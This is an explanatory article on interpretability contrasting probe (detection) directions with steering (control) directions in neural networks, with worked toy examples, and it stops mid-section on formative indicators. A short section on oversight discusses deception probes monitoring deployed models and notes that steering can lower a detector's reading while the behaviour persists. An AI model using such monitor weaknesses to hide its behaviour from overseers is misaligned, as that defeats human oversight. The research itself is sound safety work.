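# When the direction that detects a concept differs from the direction that controls it

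## Reading a concept from a network and changing it

Probing checks a neural network's internal state for a concept such as truthfulness, sentiment or refusal, and steering edits that state to change what the network does. Both usually represent the concept as a single direction in a space of several thousand dimensions, and researchers often find a direction by probing and then reuse it for steering. This reuse is not always sound, because the direction that best detects a concept may not be the best one for changing it, as Sadeghi and Becker observe in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026).

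### Hidden states and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has one vector of numbers for each token position, called the hidden state, h. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to the vector it received, so h is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. Later layers have access to the text only through these vectors, so the hidden state is a natural place to look for what the model has extracted from the text and to intervene.

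Single numbers in h seldom have a clear meaning, because one neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. Directions have proved more useful. Researchers noticed in 2013 that in some language models the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if the model stored gender as a fixed offset. The idea that networks represent concepts as directions is now called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted two new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of those papers assume the hypothesis is true to justify using linear tools. It does not hold for some concepts, such as the days of the week, which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange in a circle that no single direction can capture. Lee and colleagues argue that the hypothesis is testable only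 for a particular model, layer, concept and dataset.

### Probes

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the standard procedure. Researchers run labelled texts through a trained model without changing it, record the hidden states, and train a much smaller classifier to predict the labels from them. If the classifier is linear, it multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight and adds up the results, giving the score w·h. The weight vector w is the detection direction.

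The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, explain it as a probability: if we draw one text that has the concept and one that lacks it, both at random, the AUROC is how likely the probe is to give the first text the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, researchers can use it to compare probes whose scores are on different scales without picking a threshold for each.

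Low probe accuracy can mean that the researcher chose the wrong concept. Linear probes on a model of the board game Othello were only 62–75% accurate when the labels were "black" and "white". Accuracy rose to 99% when the labels became "my piece" and "your piece".

The simplest way to get a direction needs no training at all. Average the hidden states of the texts with the concept, average those without it, and subtract. The result is the mean difference, Δμ. Suppose a network had hidden states of only two numbers, and four statements produced the following:

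| Statement | Hidden state | Score with (2, 0) | Score with (1, −1) | State after ablation of (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, A | (2, 1) | 4 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| True, B | (6, 5) | 12 | 1 | (0, 5) |
| False, C | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 | (0, 1) |
| False, D | (4, 5) | 8 | −1 | (0, 5) |

The true statements average (4, 3) and the false ones (2, 3), so Δμ = (2, 0). Used as a probe, this direction correctly orders three of the four pairings of a true statement with a false one but puts D above A, for an AUROC of 0.75. The direction (1, −1) orders all four correctly because subtracting the second number cancels variation that true and false statements share.

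### Ways to intervene

Steering by addition replaces an activation h with h + αr, where r is the steering direction and α sets the strength. The model's weights don't change. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) helped establish the method for text generation, and the mean difference soon became a common choice of r. A small α may have no visible effect, while a large one damages the text, so researchers look for values in between.

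Ablation instead removes the component of h along the direction, so for a unit vector r, h becomes h − (h·r)r. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both methods in the typical way, adding a refusal direction to induce refusals and ablating it to suppress them. Addition tests whether more of the direction is enough to produce a behaviour, and ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on it. A third method, patching, substitutes the value that the network computed for a different input, which keeps the edit closer to values the network produces by itself.

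In the toy network, adding Δμ to the false states C and D turns them into (2, 1) and (6, 5), the states of the two true statements. (Real data are never this neat, but Bajwa and Poesio scale their steering the same way, so that a coefficient of 1 shifts a state by the distance between the class averages.) Ablating along Δμ makes A identical to C and B identical to D, so no probe of any kind could then tell true statements from false ones.

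Adding the better detector, (1, −1), instead moves C and D to (1, 0) and (5, 4). The probe now gives both a score of 1, the same as the true statements, but neither matches the hidden state of any true statement in the table. Whether the edit changes behaviour depends on how later layers respond to such states, which fitting the probe did not take into account.

### One direction for two jobs

Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, explain the intuition behind the assumption that a single direction can both detect and control a concept. If texts with the concept lie on one side of the space and texts without it on the other, then pushing a state toward the first side should promote the concept, and pushing it back should suppress it. The assumption also has practical appeal. Steering vectors usually need less data than fine-tuning, leave the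 parameters unchanged and add little overhead at run time, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). A team that already has a working probe would be able to steer the model with the probe's direction, without having to find another one.

A method can also rely on this assumption without steering along the probe's weights. Inference-time intervention, an influential steering method from 2023, pushes along the mean difference, but it uses probe accuracy to choose which attention heads (the components that move information between token positions) to steer.

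Sometimes the same direction seems to both detect a concept and control it. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a sentiment direction by several methods. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the weights of a trained probe and the mean difference pointed almost the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. Ablating the sentiment direction removed 76% of above-chance accuracy in classifying film reviews, and adding negative multiples of it made the continuation of a glowing review steadily more hostile.

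Tigges and colleagues also trained a direction specifically to change the model's output when patched. In the larger Pythia-1.4b, patching along that direction flipped 53.5% of predictions on real film reviews, compared with 17.4% for the mean difference and 16.8% for the probe. A direction trained for effect would be expected to have more effect, but the threefold gap shows that two ways of reading a concept can agree closely without either finding the strongest way to change it.

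### Decoding, use and control

Much of the confusion in this area comes from conflating three claims: that a concept can be decoded from the hidden state, that the model uses the decoded information, and that pushing the hidden state along the direction changes behaviour.

A good probe shows that a concept can be read from a network's activations. Because the probe is separate from the network, its success doesn't show what the rest of the network does with those activations. Belinkov reviews evidence that probes recover a fair amount of information even from networks with random weights. Probes can also detect a property that was not useful for the task the network was trained on. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation (from input to hidden state) and using it (from hidden state to output).

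Testing whether a model uses a property requires an intervention. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the hidden states of BERT, an early language model, and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. A probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much removing that property worsened BERT's predictions. Belinkov compares this result with an earlier study in which editing hidden states along a probe's gradient improved the model's handling of subject–verb agreement. Probes sometimes find what a model uses, but their accuracy is a poor guide to when they have done so.

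More recent papers show this mismatch more clearly. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), a probe on the model OLMo-2-1B accurately recovered the running estimate of a hidden process that an ideal predictor would keep, yet interventions failed entirely, even when they replaced the full hidden state. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the positions showing the objects flipped the answer, although probes found little there. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those positions, but patching them no longer affected the answer.

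Successful steering shows that a direction has an effect, but not that the model relies on that direction when nobody is steering, because a large addition can move the activation h to values that ordinary text never produces. Even so, successful steering is often taken as proof that the model uses the direction. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, argues that steering is needed to show this because probes may find features without causal relevance. Failed steering is also ambiguous, since the model may store the concept in a nonlinear form or spread it over directions that the edit missed.

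*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, uses a stricter standard. It counts a feature as steerable only if editing it makes the model respond as it would if its inputs really had the new value. The paper compares its terms with observability and controllability in control theory, where engineers have long treated inferring a system's state and driving it to a chosen state as separate problems.

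### Three senses of "linear representation"

The phrase "linear representation" invites the same conflation. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three things that people mean by it:

- **Subspace.** Pairs that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", all differ along one common direction.
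- **Measurement.** A linear probe can read off the probability that the concept takes a given value.
- **Intervention.** Adding a suitable vector changes the concept while leaving other concepts alone.

Measurement corresponds to decoding. Intervention is a strict form of control because it must not change other concepts. The list does not include whether the model uses the concept in its ordinary operation.

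Park and colleagues tested all three senses on LLaMA-2 7B. A French-to-Spanish direction computed from word pairs separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, but a male-to-female direction did not. To test intervention, they gave the model the phrase "Long live the" and added a male-to-female vector. At a strength of 0.1, "Queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word, and at 0.3, "king" had dropped out of the top five. They also proved that the three senses can be unified, but the proof requires a special way of measuring angles between vectors and covers only the last layer. Lee and colleagues note that most probing and steering is done in the middle layers, where the proof does not apply.

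*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of mathematical object, although both are stored as lists of d numbers. A steering vector is a displacement, and a probe is a rule for turning a state into a score. Suppose someone rewrites the toy network so that the first number in every hidden state is ten times larger, and adjusts the later layers to compensate. The displacement (2, 0) becomes (20, 0), but the probe (1, −1) has to become (0.1, −1) to give the same scores as before. The angle between them changes, though the network computes exactly what it did. Saying that a probe and a steering vector "point the same way" therefore depends on a choice of coordinates, or of a measure of angles, that the network's behaviour alone does not determine. Sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden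 state into many features, use one vector to read each feature and another to write it.

### Why oversight needs both

Developers want to look inside models partly because outputs don't fully show how a model works. Bajwa and Poesio point out that the reasoning a model writes down does not always match the computation behind its answer. A probe for deception could run alongside a deployed model, using a fraction of the compute a second model would need to read the transcript.

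Correlation may be enough for detecting a concept. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a deception detector is useful even if it cannot distinguish features that only recognise deception from mechanisms that cause it, because flagging both helps to catch the mechanisms. The detector must also work on new kinds of text, and a probe that relies on a pattern found only in its training data will not.

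Correcting a model requires a direction that influences its behaviour. Psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, similarly distinguishes indicators that are effects of a trait from indicators that are causes of it. Changing an effect may not change the trait. Likewise, an engineer who pushes along a merely correlated direction may lower the detector's reading while the behaviour continues. The outcome can also be worse than no change. Torop and colleagues found vectors in three language models that detect a concept well but, when added, reliably push the model's behaviour the opposite way.

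## Why correlated variation tilts the best detector

A probe's weights can point away from the direction along which a concept shifts the hidden state, even when the probe is optimal and the data are unlimited. Neuroscientists described the statistical cause before anyone steered a language model. They train linear classifiers on brain recordings, for example to tell imagined movements of the left hand from those of the right. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed that a classifier's weights can be badly misleading about where in the brain a process occurs. A sensor that picks up no trace of the process can receive a large weight, so a surgeon who relied on the weights might cut the wrong tissue.

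### Signal and distractor

Their simplest example has two sensors. The first records the signal of interest plus a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, so x₁ = s + d. The second records only the disturbance, so x₂ = d. Subtracting the second reading from the first gives the signal exactly, so the best classifier has the weights (1, −1). It weights the second sensor as heavily as the first, although the second contains no signal.

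The filter is the weight vector (1, −1), which extracts the signal from the data. The pattern is the vector (1, 0), which shows how the data change when the signal goes up by one. For a language model, the filter is the probe's detection direction, and the pattern is the direction the hidden state moves when the concept changes. The disturbance, or distractor, is anything else that makes hidden states vary, including topic, sentence length and other concepts.

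The sign of a weight does not reveal a distractor either. *Shared and unique brain network features* describes a hypothetical study that predicts cognitive ability from two brain measurements. One equals ability minus head motion, and the other equals head motion alone. Their sum predicts ability perfectly, so both weights are +1, and anyone reading the weights would conclude that both measurements are strongly related to ability.

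*Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) applied the argument to neural networks, using an example with a signal along (1, 0) and a distractor along (1, 1). The best filter is again (1, −1), at a right angle to the distractor. In this two-dimensional case, the distractor alone determines the line on which the filter lies. Turning the signal changes only the filter's length or sign, so the signal's direction can't be recovered from the weights without the data.

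With many distractors, or with noise that no combination of measurements cancels, the filter must balance amplifying the signal against suppressing everything else, the two functions Haufe and colleagues describe. The pattern would be the best choice for amplification alone, but suppression tilts the filter toward being perpendicular to the strongest distractors.

### The Fisher discriminant

The compromise has an exact form. Let Σ be the within-class covariance, a table of how strongly each pair of numbers in the hidden state varies together among texts with the same label. A probe w gives the two classes average scores that differ by w·Δμ, where Δμ is the mean difference. Within each class, its scores have variance wᵀΣw. A good probe makes the gap large compared with the spread, so the quantity to maximise is

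(w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw).

At the maximum, Σw must be parallel to Δμ. Solving for w gives the Fisher discriminant,

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ.

Sadeghi and Becker note that if both classes follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC.

A hidden state with two numbers, h₁ and h₂, is enough to see the tilt. Let y be 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for texts without it, and let d and e be independent random noise, each with variance 1. Suppose that

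h₁ = 2y + d + e and h₂ = d.

The concept raises h₁ by 2 and doesn't change h₂, so Δμ = (2, 0). Within a class, h₁ has variance 2, h₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1 because they share d. This gives Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], with inverse [[1, −1], [−1, 2]]. Multiplying the inverse by Δμ gives w = (2, −2). Only the direction of w matters for ranking examples, so we can write the filter as (1, −1), which is 45 degrees from the mean difference.

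| Probe | Gap between class averages | Variance within a class | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the direction of Δμ | 2 | 2 | 0.84 |
| (1, −1), the filter | 2 | 1 | 0.92 |
| (0, 1), h₂ alone | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

For Gaussian scores with equal variances, the AUROC is Φ(gap / √(2 × variance)), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The first two probes have the same gap. The filter has the highest AUROC because subtracting h₂ from h₁ removes d, leaving 2y + e. The e remains because h₂ contains no information about it. The best probe gives h₂ a weight of the same size as h₁'s, even though h₂ alone can't detect the concept.

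When only h₁ differs between the classes, the weight on h₂ relative to h₁ is minus their covariance divided by the variance of h₂. Here the covariance and variance are both 1, so the relative weight is −1. Haufe and colleagues give an example with covariance −0.30 and variance 0.15, so the uninformative measurement, h₂, gets twice the weight of the informative one, h₁. The probe's scores correlate with the label at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for h₁ alone.

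### Recovering the pattern

Since the filter mixes the concept with everything it has to cancel, Haufe and colleagues looked for a way back from filter to pattern. Write s for the probe's score w·h, with all quantities measured from their averages. Suppose the hidden state is the pattern times the score plus a remainder, h = as + ε, and require the remainder to be uncorrelated with the score. Multiplying both sides by s and averaging removes ε. What is left is

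a = Σₕw / Var(s),

where Σₕ is the covariance of all the hidden states, with both classes pooled. The pattern is covariance times filter, up to scale. Each of its entries is the covariance between one number in the hidden state and the probe's score, divided by the variance of the score. For several scores at once, the formula becomes A = ΣₕWΣₛ⁻¹, with one filter in each column of W, one pattern in each column of A, and Σₛ as the covariance of the scores.

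In the example, pooling two classes of equal size adds 1 to the variance of h₁, so Σₕ = [[3, 1], [1, 1]]. Multiplying by the filter (1, −1) gives (2, 0), and dividing by the score's variance of 2 gives (1, 0), which has no misleading weight on h₂. For a Fisher discriminant, the formula always returns the direction of Δμ, so a researcher with labelled texts can subtract the class averages instead of training a probe. The formula is more useful when the score comes from another kind of probe or from a method that uses no labels.

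Filter and pattern coincide whenever Δμ is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that multiplying Δμ by Σ changes its length but not the line it lies on. This is always true when the numbers in the hidden state are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Haufe and colleagues state the condition more loosely, requiring only that the measurements be uncorrelated, but the two vectors can still differ if the variances are unequal. If h₁ and h₂ were uncorrelated with variances 4 and 1, and Δμ were (2, 2), the filter would be (0.5, 2), tilted by 31 degrees toward h₂, which has the lower variance. Filter and pattern can also coincide when measurements are correlated, if the correlation is symmetric around Δμ, as with Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and the same Δμ.

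Haufe and colleagues checked the formula on 100 simulated datasets with 64 sensors each. The signal made up 10% of the data, an overlapping distractor 60% and random noise 30%. Patterns recovered from logistic regression probes had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true signal pattern, while the raw filters reached only 0.44 to 0.76. All the filters put large weights on a corner of the sensor grid with no signal in it, consistently enough to pass a significance test. Penalising large weights during training, a common remedy, raised the filters' correlation from 0.44 to at most 0.76.

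They also tested real recordings from a person resting with closed eyes. A single electrical source in the brain accounted almost perfectly for each of five patterns, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but much less well for the corresponding filters, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.56. The physics of the skull makes smooth, source-like patterns plausible, which provides an outside check that isn't available for hidden states. Researchers still use the correction on brain data, and *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings for the same reason.

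Patterns are also more stable, because they do not depend on the details of the noise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained each of its probes five times, holding out a different part of the data each time, and compared the least similar pair. The median cosine similarity between the two weight vectors was 0.82 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B. For both the pattern and the mean difference, it was 0.99. A team that steers along a probe's weights may therefore steer in a noticeably different direction after retraining the probe on slightly different questions.

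### What a pattern leaves out

The pattern describes how the data vary with a probe's score, not how the probe computes that score. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) criticises Haufe's formula for obscuring this, since the result depends on the filter only through its predictions. In the two-number example, a probe that reads h₂ and ignores h₁ has weights (0, 1), which show that it uses only h₂. Its pattern is (1, 1), because h₁ rises and falls with h₂.

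Correlated concepts cause a different problem, because the mean difference Δμ contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of texts. If the true statements in a dataset were also shorter, Δμ would combine a truth component with a length component, and adding it would push the model toward both. Haufe and colleagues warn that most of the methods they discuss cannot separate processes that vary together, and that data analysis alone cannot determine whether such a correlation comes from the brain or from a badly designed experiment. The pattern excludes distractors only if they are balanced across the two classes.

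Real probes also seldom equal the Fisher discriminant. Researchers often have fewer labelled texts than the hidden state has numbers, so Σ has no inverse. They can add a constant λ to each variance before inverting, which gives w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, where I is the identity matrix. With λ = 1, the example's probe becomes (2, −1), which is 27 degrees from Δμ and has an AUROC of 0.90. As λ grows, the probe's direction approaches that of Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker use this family of directions to compare probing with steering in language models. They caution that a trained logistic probe can point in a different direction from any of these. When there are more dimensions than examples and the classes are perfectly separable, it approaches the direction with the widest margin between the classes as its penalty goes to zero.

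### Whether the pattern must steer better

Statistics alone supports probing with the filter, but it does not show that one should steer with the pattern. The case for steering with the pattern is that it is the direction in which the concept moves the hidden state h, whereas the filter is contaminated by distractors. But the effect of steering also depends on the layers after h, which the argument has not yet considered.

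Haufe and colleagues' patterns describe how brain activity changes with an experimental condition. In optogenetics, by contrast, researchers use light to control neurons and then watch behaviour. For such experiments, they write, the interpretable model is one that predicts behaviour from brain activity. Steering a language model is the same type of experiment, because the researcher sets the hidden state and observes the output. The weights that matter are therefore those that turn the hidden state into behaviour.

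Suppose the later layers in the two-number example compute the concept as accurately as possible, by applying the filter (1, −1) to h. A push of length 1 along the pattern moves the state by (1, 0) and raises the layers' readout by 1. A push of length 1 along the filter moves the state by about (0.71, −0.71) and raises the readout by 1.41. For any linear readout, the push of a given length that raises it most is along the readout's weights, so by this measure the best detector is also the best steering direction.

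Some evidence suggests that the components of trained networks use tilted filters. Kindermans and colleagues examined the neurons of VGG-16, an image classifier. For each neuron, they used a candidate direction to estimate the part of the input that produces the neuron's output, subtracted that estimate, and measured how well a linear model could still predict the output from the remainder. The neuron's own weight vector removed some of the information in the first layer, but in higher layers it did little better than a random direction. Patterns fitted to the data removed much more. Kindermans and colleagues chose the patterns to do well on this measure, so their success on new images is less surprising than the failure of the weights. That failure suggests that the weights inside the network, like those of a probe, mainly reflect what each neuron has to cancel.

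Comparing pushes of the same length may be wrong, though, since hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance measures a displacement δ relative to the data's covariance Σ, and its square is δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. To raise the reading by 1, the researcher can add (1, 0), along the pattern, or (0.5, −0.5), along the filter. The squared distance is 1 for the pattern and 1.25 for the filter. The filter's push is shorter but has the larger Mahalanobis distance because it raises h₁ while lowering h₂, and the two tend to rise and fall together in the data.

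| Push | Change in reading, push of length 1 | Squared Mahalanobis cost of raising the reading by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Along the pattern, (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Along the filter, (1, −1) | 1.41 | 1.25 |

The pattern's advantage here is general. Among all pushes that change a linear reading w·h by the same amount, the one with the smallest squared Mahalanobis length is parallel to Σw, the product of covariance and filter that recovers the pattern. If w is the Fisher discriminant, that direction is Δμ. A penalty of 25% is modest, but it depends on how unequal the variances are. If the greatest variance in any direction were 100 times the least, the penalty could reach a factor of about 25.

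The difference matters more for a push large enough to cover the whole gap between the classes. Adding (1, −1) to the average state without the concept raises the reading by 2, as adding Δμ would, but it leaves h₂ one standard deviation below its average in either class. A later layer that uses h₂ for some other purpose would receive an unusual value. Researchers cannot tell from the covariance of the hidden states whether that damages the text, but they can measure how much the push changes the model's outputs.

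Both comparisons also assumed that the later layers read the concept with the optimal filter. If they read h₁ alone, a push of length 1 along the pattern raises their reading by 1, while the same push along the filter raises it by only 0.71. If they read with weights (1, 3), their reading still goes up with the concept in ordinary data, though noisily. A push along the pattern again raises it by 1, but a push along the filter lowers it by 1.41. Pushing along the direction that best detects a concept can therefore shift a concept-related behaviour the opposite way.

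The pattern is not always the right direction for steering either. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, gave the name "predict/control discrepancy" to cases where the best vector for predicting behaviour differs from the best one for steering it. They also proposed a possible cause beyond ordinary noise, in an analysis they call speculative. Suppose a layer copies information about the previous token into the current position, transformed by a matrix A so that it does not mix with information about the current token. A toxic current token then adds a vector v to the hidden state, and a toxic previous token adds a different vector, Av. A probe trained at a harmless final word would detect toxicity through Av alone. But the next word may depend more on v, so the best intervention would subtract a mixture of v and Av, in proportions that only experiments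 could determine. The mean difference at that final word would also be Av, so replacing the filter with the pattern would not solve the problem.

### Removing a concept

The case for using the pattern is stronger when the aim is to erase a concept by ablation. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) proves that removing a single direction leaves no linearly readable information about a concept if and only if that direction is the pattern. If a researcher removes the filter instead, the original probe fails, but another linear probe can still recover the concept.

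In the two-number example, ablating (1, 0) leaves only h₂, so the AUROC of any linear probe falls to 0.50. Ablating (1, −1) leaves every state on the line through (1, 1), where the old probe always gives a score of 0. A new probe that reads h₁ + h₂ still has a gap of 2 between the classes, with a variance of 5, and an AUROC of 0.74. An engineer who checked the ablation with the old probe would wrongly conclude that the concept was gone.

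The proof covers only linear information at one layer, so erasing the concept there need not change the model's behaviour.

### Features that overlap

The distractor so far has been noise, but it could also be another concept that the network represents. Suppose the hidden state is a sum of features, h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the amounts of each feature and v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (1, 1) are the directions in which the network writes them. To read f₁ exactly, a probe must have a dot product of 1 with v₁ and 0 with v₂, and the only such vector is (1, −1). To read f₂ exactly, the probe must be (0, 1).

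With more features, the exact reader of each one is still orthogonal to the writing directions of all the others. The readers and the writing directions form dual bases. If the writing directions are the columns of an invertible matrix V, the readers are the columns of the transposed inverse of V. The two sets are identical only when the writing directions have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another. Haufe's formula reduces to the same inversion when there are as many scores as measurements.

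Steering with a reader also changes other features. Adding v₁ = (1, 0) to the hidden state raises f₁ by 1 and leaves f₂ unchanged, while adding the reader (1, −1) raises f₁ by 2 and lowers f₂ by 1. If f₁ were truthfulness and f₂ politeness, steering with the truthfulness reader would also make the model less polite.

These roles are easy to mix up. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that decomposing activations in isolation tends to find features that explain the statistics of the activations rather than features that the model's own computations use. In the discussion of the post, one participant said that the best vector for probing is not the best for steering, because the inverse of a matrix is generally not its transpose. Another objected that a feature's vector v must be its best probe, since no other vector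 of the same length has a larger dot product with v. This holds for a feature on its own, but when a second feature is present, the probe (1, 0) responds to v₂ as strongly as to v₁. The objector soon reached the same conclusion and added that the optimal probe should be orthogonal to the other features' vectors.

The first participant, however, had assigned the roles the other way. On that account one probes with the feature's own vector and steers with a vector orthogonal to all the others, so that no other feature changes. For features written into the hidden state as a sum, this is backwards. It is correct if each vector instead specifies how a feature is read, so that the amount of feature 1 is by definition v₁·h and the amount of feature 2 is v₂·h. With the same two vectors, the two definitions give opposite answers:

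| | v₁ and v₂ write the features | v₁ and v₂ read the features |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ | f₁ = v₁·h and f₂ = v₂·h |
| Exact probe for feature 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Push that changes only feature 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |

The choice is more than a convention because earlier layers write to a hidden state and later layers read from it. If an earlier layer adds a fixed vector whenever a text is toxic, that vector gives toxicity a writing direction, and we have to derive the probe from it. If we care about a quantity that a later layer computes from h, we start with the reading direction and derive the push. Data on hidden states can show how concepts and activations vary together, but not which quantities the later layers compute.

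Networks may also represent more features than the hidden state has dimensions. The writing directions of the other features then usually span the whole space, so no nonzero vector is orthogonal to all of them. Wattenberg and Viégas describe the usual assumption that only a few features are active at a time and that their directions are nearly orthogonal. Each feature's writing direction can then also be used to detect it approximately, and the gap between reading and writing directions is small. The gap grows as features overlap more or tend to appear together.

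### Concept activation vectors in image classifiers

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared filters with patterns in networks that classify images. Researchers in that field represent concepts by concept activation vectors. These are usually filters, because they are the weights of a linear classifier, most often a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. Pahde and colleagues proposed using the pattern instead, which is the mean difference when a concept is either present or absent.

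They began with a two-dimensional toy experiment in which the concept shifts points along the horizontal axis. When they added noise along a slanted line and rotated that line, the pattern stayed on the axis, but the filter tilted away from it because this reduced the variance of its scores. They proved that logistic regression and SVMs both favour the tilted direction, with the same ratio of covariance to variance as in the two-number example. They then stretched the horizontal axis by a factor of 1,000. The pattern grew by that factor and the filter's horizontal weight shrank by it, leaving the filter almost entirely along the irrelevant axis. Rescaling the data before training would prevent this, but researchers commonly skip that step.

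For real networks, they needed concepts whose true direction they could measure. They stamped dates on 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC2019, a collection of skin photographs, and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group of the Pediatric Bone Age dataset. They also generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by one body part. Because they could produce the same image with and without the concept, they could measure how far and in which direction the concept moved the hidden state. The pattern was closer to this displacement in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and all three datasets, while the filter was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. The pattern's advantage is partly expected, because it is a mean difference, which estimates the average displacement.

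A more demanding test was whether the vectors correctly identify what a network uses. Pahde and colleagues multiplied each vector by the gradient of the network's output. The sign of the result shows whether a small step along the vector would raise or lower that output, and they counted how often it was positive. A share of one half means the concept has no consistent influence. The bird classifiers must depend on the part that defines each class, because every other part is random, so the share should be far from one half. The pattern showed the strongest possible dependence in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. The measured dependence was weaker with filters, and for some images of wings the noise in the filter reversed the sign. In ResNet18, all the vectors gave a perfect result.

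They then used the vectors to repair networks that had learned to treat the dates or the brightness as a shortcut. The repair method continues training with a penalty on the network's sensitivity to steps along the vector. Afterwards they measured accuracy on test images that all contained the misleading feature:

| Network and misleading feature | Before repair | Repaired with SVM filter | Repaired with pattern |
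|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, dates | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| VGG16, brightness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| ResNet18, dates | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18, brightness | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| EfficientNet-B0, dates | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

The two-number example shows why the filter can fail so badly. Training a network to ignore steps along (1, −1) still allows its later layers to read with (1, 1), which responds fully when the concept shifts the state by (2, 0). Training it to ignore steps along (1, 0) rules out that readout. The pattern suits this task because a date on a photograph moves the hidden state as dates naturally do, and the repair has to stop the network from responding to exactly that movement. These accuracies don't show which direction is better for steering a fixed network by adding a vector, which is a different task.

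In ResNet18, however, the pattern did worse than the filter against brightness, which Pahde and colleagues tentatively attribute to useful signals that are correlated with the misleading one. Correcting the same network for the dates with the pattern lowered its accuracy on clean images from 0.84 to 0.76, while the SVM filter lowered it to 0.82. For sticking plasters, which occur naturally in the skin photographs, the choice of vector made almost no difference, as ResNet18 had hardly relied on them.

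Pahde and colleagues still recommend considering filters when the task is to decide whether a concept is present. Their example is the concept bottleneck model, which scores each input on a list of concepts and predicts from those scores. The scores must separate the classes cleanly, but the vectors used to compute them don't have to match the concepts' true directions.

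## Reflective and formative indicators, applied to hidden states

Filters and patterns are both computed from how hidden states and labels vary together, so neither can show whether the activations cause a concept or result from it. Psychologists and sociologists face the same problem when they ask whether survey answers result from an attribute of the respondent or together define it. They use a reflective model for the first case and a formative model for the second. The difference between these models helps explain why reading a concept and changing it can require different vectors.

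In *On the Nature and Direction of Relationships Between Constructs and Measures*, Edwards and Bagozzi (2000) define a measure as an observed score, such as the number a respondent circles on a survey. A construct is the researchers' term for the phenomenon they want to study, such as job satisfaction, and the measures they use to assess it are its indicators. Reflective indicators are effects of the construct, while formative indicators are causes or parts of it.

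### Reflective indicators

The reflective model is

xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ,

where η is the construct, xᵢ is one of its indicators, and εᵢ is everything else that affects that indicator. The loading λᵢ is the amount by which the indicator rises when the construct rises by one. A thermometer reading is a reflective indicator of the temperature of the air. Edwards, in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, gives the example of an employee's sense of autonomy, which influences answers to survey items such as "Making my own decisions".

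Researchers can't observe η directly, but they can check some of the model's consequences. If the errors are independent, the indicators correlate only because they share a cause. For standardised variables, the correlation between any two indicators is then the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 imply correlations of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Three indicators give three correlations, just enough to solve for the three loadings. With four or more indicators, there are more correlations than loadings, so researchers can test whether the model fits the data. According to Bollen and Bauldry's *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, the first analysis of this kind was Charles Spearman's 1904 study of intelligence.

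### Formative indicators

The formative model reverses the direction:

η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + γₙxₙ + ζ.

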